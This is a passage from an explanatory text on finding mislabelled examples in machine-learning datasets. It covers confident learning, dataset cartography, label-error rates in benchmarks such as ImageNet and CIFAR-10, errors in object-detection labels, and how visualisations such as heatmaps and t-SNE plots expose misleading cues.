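In the example, the experts knew the error rate before anyone had trained a network, but they had to check thousands of labels. Confident learning reduces this work by choosing which labels to check. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from a classifier's probabilities for each example, computed by a version of the classifier that did not train on that example. For each class, they calculate a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. If an example labelled "cat" reaches the threshold for "dog", the method counts it as a probable dog. (If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins.)

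Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". A photograph labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.65 for "dog" counts as a probable labelling error, but one labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.7 for "cat" does not, because this classifier often gives "cat" high probabilities. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which is not quite realistic, since people are more likely to mislabel a blurred photograph than a sharp one.

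Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten standard test sets. They showed each flagged example, or a random sample in the two largest datasets, to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. These are five of the results:

| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed as wrong | Share confirmed |
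|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| IMDb film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93 | 82 | 88% |

The estimated share of wrong labels averages at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. Some of the images flagged as errors were correctly labelled but unusual, such as a view of the runway from an aeroplane's cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognise.

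*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) introduced training-dynamics maps, which instead use information from the training process. The method records the probability that the network gives an example's label after each pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An example with the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 has a confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.05, which makes it "hard to learn". One with 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, which makes it "ambiguous". Mislabelled examples tend to be hard to learn. The record remains useful even if the network eventually memorises a wrong label, because it includes the earlier passes.

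In two language datasets, people judged 67% and 76% of the examples flagged using these measures to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the others. The measures were fairly stable, with correlations of at least 0.75 between random seeds. However, *When is dataset cartography ineffective?* (2025) found that using the maps to choose training data did not make a question-answering model more robust to misleading text.

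Both methods can confuse a hard example with a mislabelled one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens on ImageNet's validation images, using a later human relabelling, which found 11.1% of the labels wrong. That is nearly twice the share that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, although the two studies define errors differently. A single ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the images, and 28% of these had wrong labels. Its mistakes therefore included about 63% of all the wrong labels, but a person would have to check nearly four images, on average, to find each one.

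Flagging only the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong raised the share of wrong labels to 61%, but found only about a fifth of all the label errors. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the label and flagging the same number gave 58%. Only 11% of the images that all 66 got wrong were correctly labelled photographs of a single object in which no classifier recognised anything. Most of the images that seemed hardest were therefore hard because of their labels or because they showed several objects.

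Label errors are harder to find in object detection, where annotators can also miss an object or draw its box in the wrong place. In the benchmark in *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025), even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. Earlier studies had mostly evaluated such methods on artificial errors, but *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested several on real ones, and all of them struggled. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trained a detector on planted errors and did find real ones in several standard datasets, but does not claim to have found them all. A method's success with randomly planted errors, like those in many experiments on label noise, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it finds annotators' mistakes.

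### What the pictures add

These methods produce a list of suspicious examples but don't show what the examples have in common, and pictures can help with that. If the heatmaps for many flagged photographs highlight the same corner, the photographs may share a tag and perhaps a source. If the flagged examples are close together in a t-SNE plot, they may be near-duplicates or belong to a subgroup that the annotators misunderstood. Sorting the examples by source or looking up their nearest neighbours would test these ideas.

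Pictures are most useful for finding misleading cues, which a search for wrong labels would miss because the labels are correct. A network that relies on snow to recognise wolves is confident about every wolf in snow, so confident learning would flag none of those photographs. It might flag a correctly labelled wolf on grass, which the network classifies as a husky, but someone who only checked the label would dismiss this as a false alarm. A heatmap that highlights the grass would suggest that the network relies on the background. To test this, the researcher could add wolves on grass and huskies in snow to the training data, retrain several networks, and check whether they now recognise other wolves on grass.
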